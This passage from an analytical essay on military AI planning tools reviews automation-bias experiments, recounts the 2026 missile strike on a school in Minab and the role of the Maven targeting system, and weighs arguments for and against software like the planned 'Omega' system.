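All these rules rely on people noticing when software is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence *automation bias*. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make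 officers worse at spotting an AI's errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained staff may behave differently.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a higher-stakes decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). People briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave them a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed with them, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were relying mostly on a fading memory, which probably made them easier to sway than an analyst looking at a photograph.

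Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Doctors who received sound advice scored about 85 per cent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent.

In a smaller medical experiment with more encouraging results, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases an expert dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

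None of these experiments involved a military staff checking a campaign plan, so their percentages don't apply to Omega. A plan is harder to check than a single image, but a staff has more people to check it and can ask where a number came from. The medical results suggest that advice can improve average performance while adding mistakes the expert would not have made alone.

Repeated use of planning software may gradually weaken officers' own skills. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice and that relying on software erodes it. Their claim is not an experimental result, but it is plausible, because an officer who has never built a tanker schedule may not notice a strange one. A Senate bill by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether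 AI weakens such skills.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. No report links Omega to the strike.

American forces were using Maven, which combines intelligence on a digital map and passes possible targets to officers for a decision. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as the military could process before Maven, according to Just Security.

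The error in the target data was years old. US intelligence had once identified the site as military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from officials quoted in the US press in September, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

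Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. Officers may have believed the software was checking the age of the data when nobody had built it to do so, in which case the data's age went unchecked.

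*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found several causes for the strike, including over-reliance on AI and staffing cuts. The headline names only AI, so it is stronger than those findings. Other press reports mention warnings that commanders ignored.

The pace of the strikes may matter less than it seems. If one analyst needed 30 minutes to compare a target with recent images, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 analysts working around the clock could finish in a day. A military that can launch a war on this scale could find that many analysts. Planners also usually choose many fixed targets long before a war begins, so they may have had weeks to look at the school, though it is not public whether anyone did.

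Maven's exact role is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that the software recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the safeguard that Smack relies on failed in this strike, because a person with the authority to refuse the target approved it.

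Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it. In July, lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. A UN mission has said there are grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

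Omega also takes its data from other companies' systems, so the agreement should specify who checks the age of each target record. SOCOM could act on this lesson without waiting for the inquiry. A plan could then show "last confirmed 2013" beside a building's coordinates.

### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

Anna Hehir works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. She argues that the technology is too unreliable and too hard to explain for life-and-death decisions. Anthropic made a narrower argument about reliability when it refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons. Hehir's objection applies more strongly to planning software than the phrase "decision support" suggests, because a plan determines who will be near an explosion.

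Supporters can reply that people are unreliable too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on errors by overwhelmed personnel. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. A program could compare every target with new images each night, which no staff would have time to do. On this view, Minab shows the need for more software of the right kind.

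Critics reasonably answer that software spreads its mistakes. Seven staffs planning by hand will make different errors, and one may notice another's. If all seven use the same model, they may share a blind spot, a problem Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call algorithmic monoculture. The supporters' best response is that one correction can also reach all seven, while staffs planning by hand would each have to learn the lesson separately.

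The two sides also disagree about waste. Markoff's case for Omega began with the shortage of munitions in Mosul, and a plan that achieves the same result with half the missiles would save money and probably lives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue more broadly in *Beyond Targeting* for using AI in military decisions other than choosing targets. They cite an Army corps that used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

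Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that such efficiency wins wars. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the admiral commanding the campaign had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Smack could fairly answer that Omega is meant to fix this problem by tying each strike to an objective. But if the objective is wrong or unreachable, the software will only help commanders pursue it more efficiently.

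Greater efficiency can also increase total harm while reducing the error rate. Suppose a staff working by hand makes four serious mistakes in striking 1,000 targets. Software halves the error rate but lets the staff strike 10,000 targets, so the total rises to 20. Both sides could cite these figures truthfully. Whether the extra 9,000 strikes were worth it depends on what they achieved, which is for the commander and the government to judge.

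An exercise could test much of this. Organisers could plant 20 errors in a list of 1,000 targets, including a former barracks that is now a school, and give the list to two trained staffs, one with the software and one without. They could then repeat the exercise at twice the pace. If the staff with the software found 18 errors and the other found 12, Hehir's argument about reliability would be weaker, at least for that task. If the result reversed at the faster pace, commanders would know roughly where to limit the pace when using the software. The exercise could not settle whether it is wrong in principle to let a machine help decide whom to kill.

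Real operations could supply better evidence if anyone collected it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine gave it. Checking Omega's answers would require a record of the options it offered, the data behind them, how long the officer looked before approving, and what each weapon hit.
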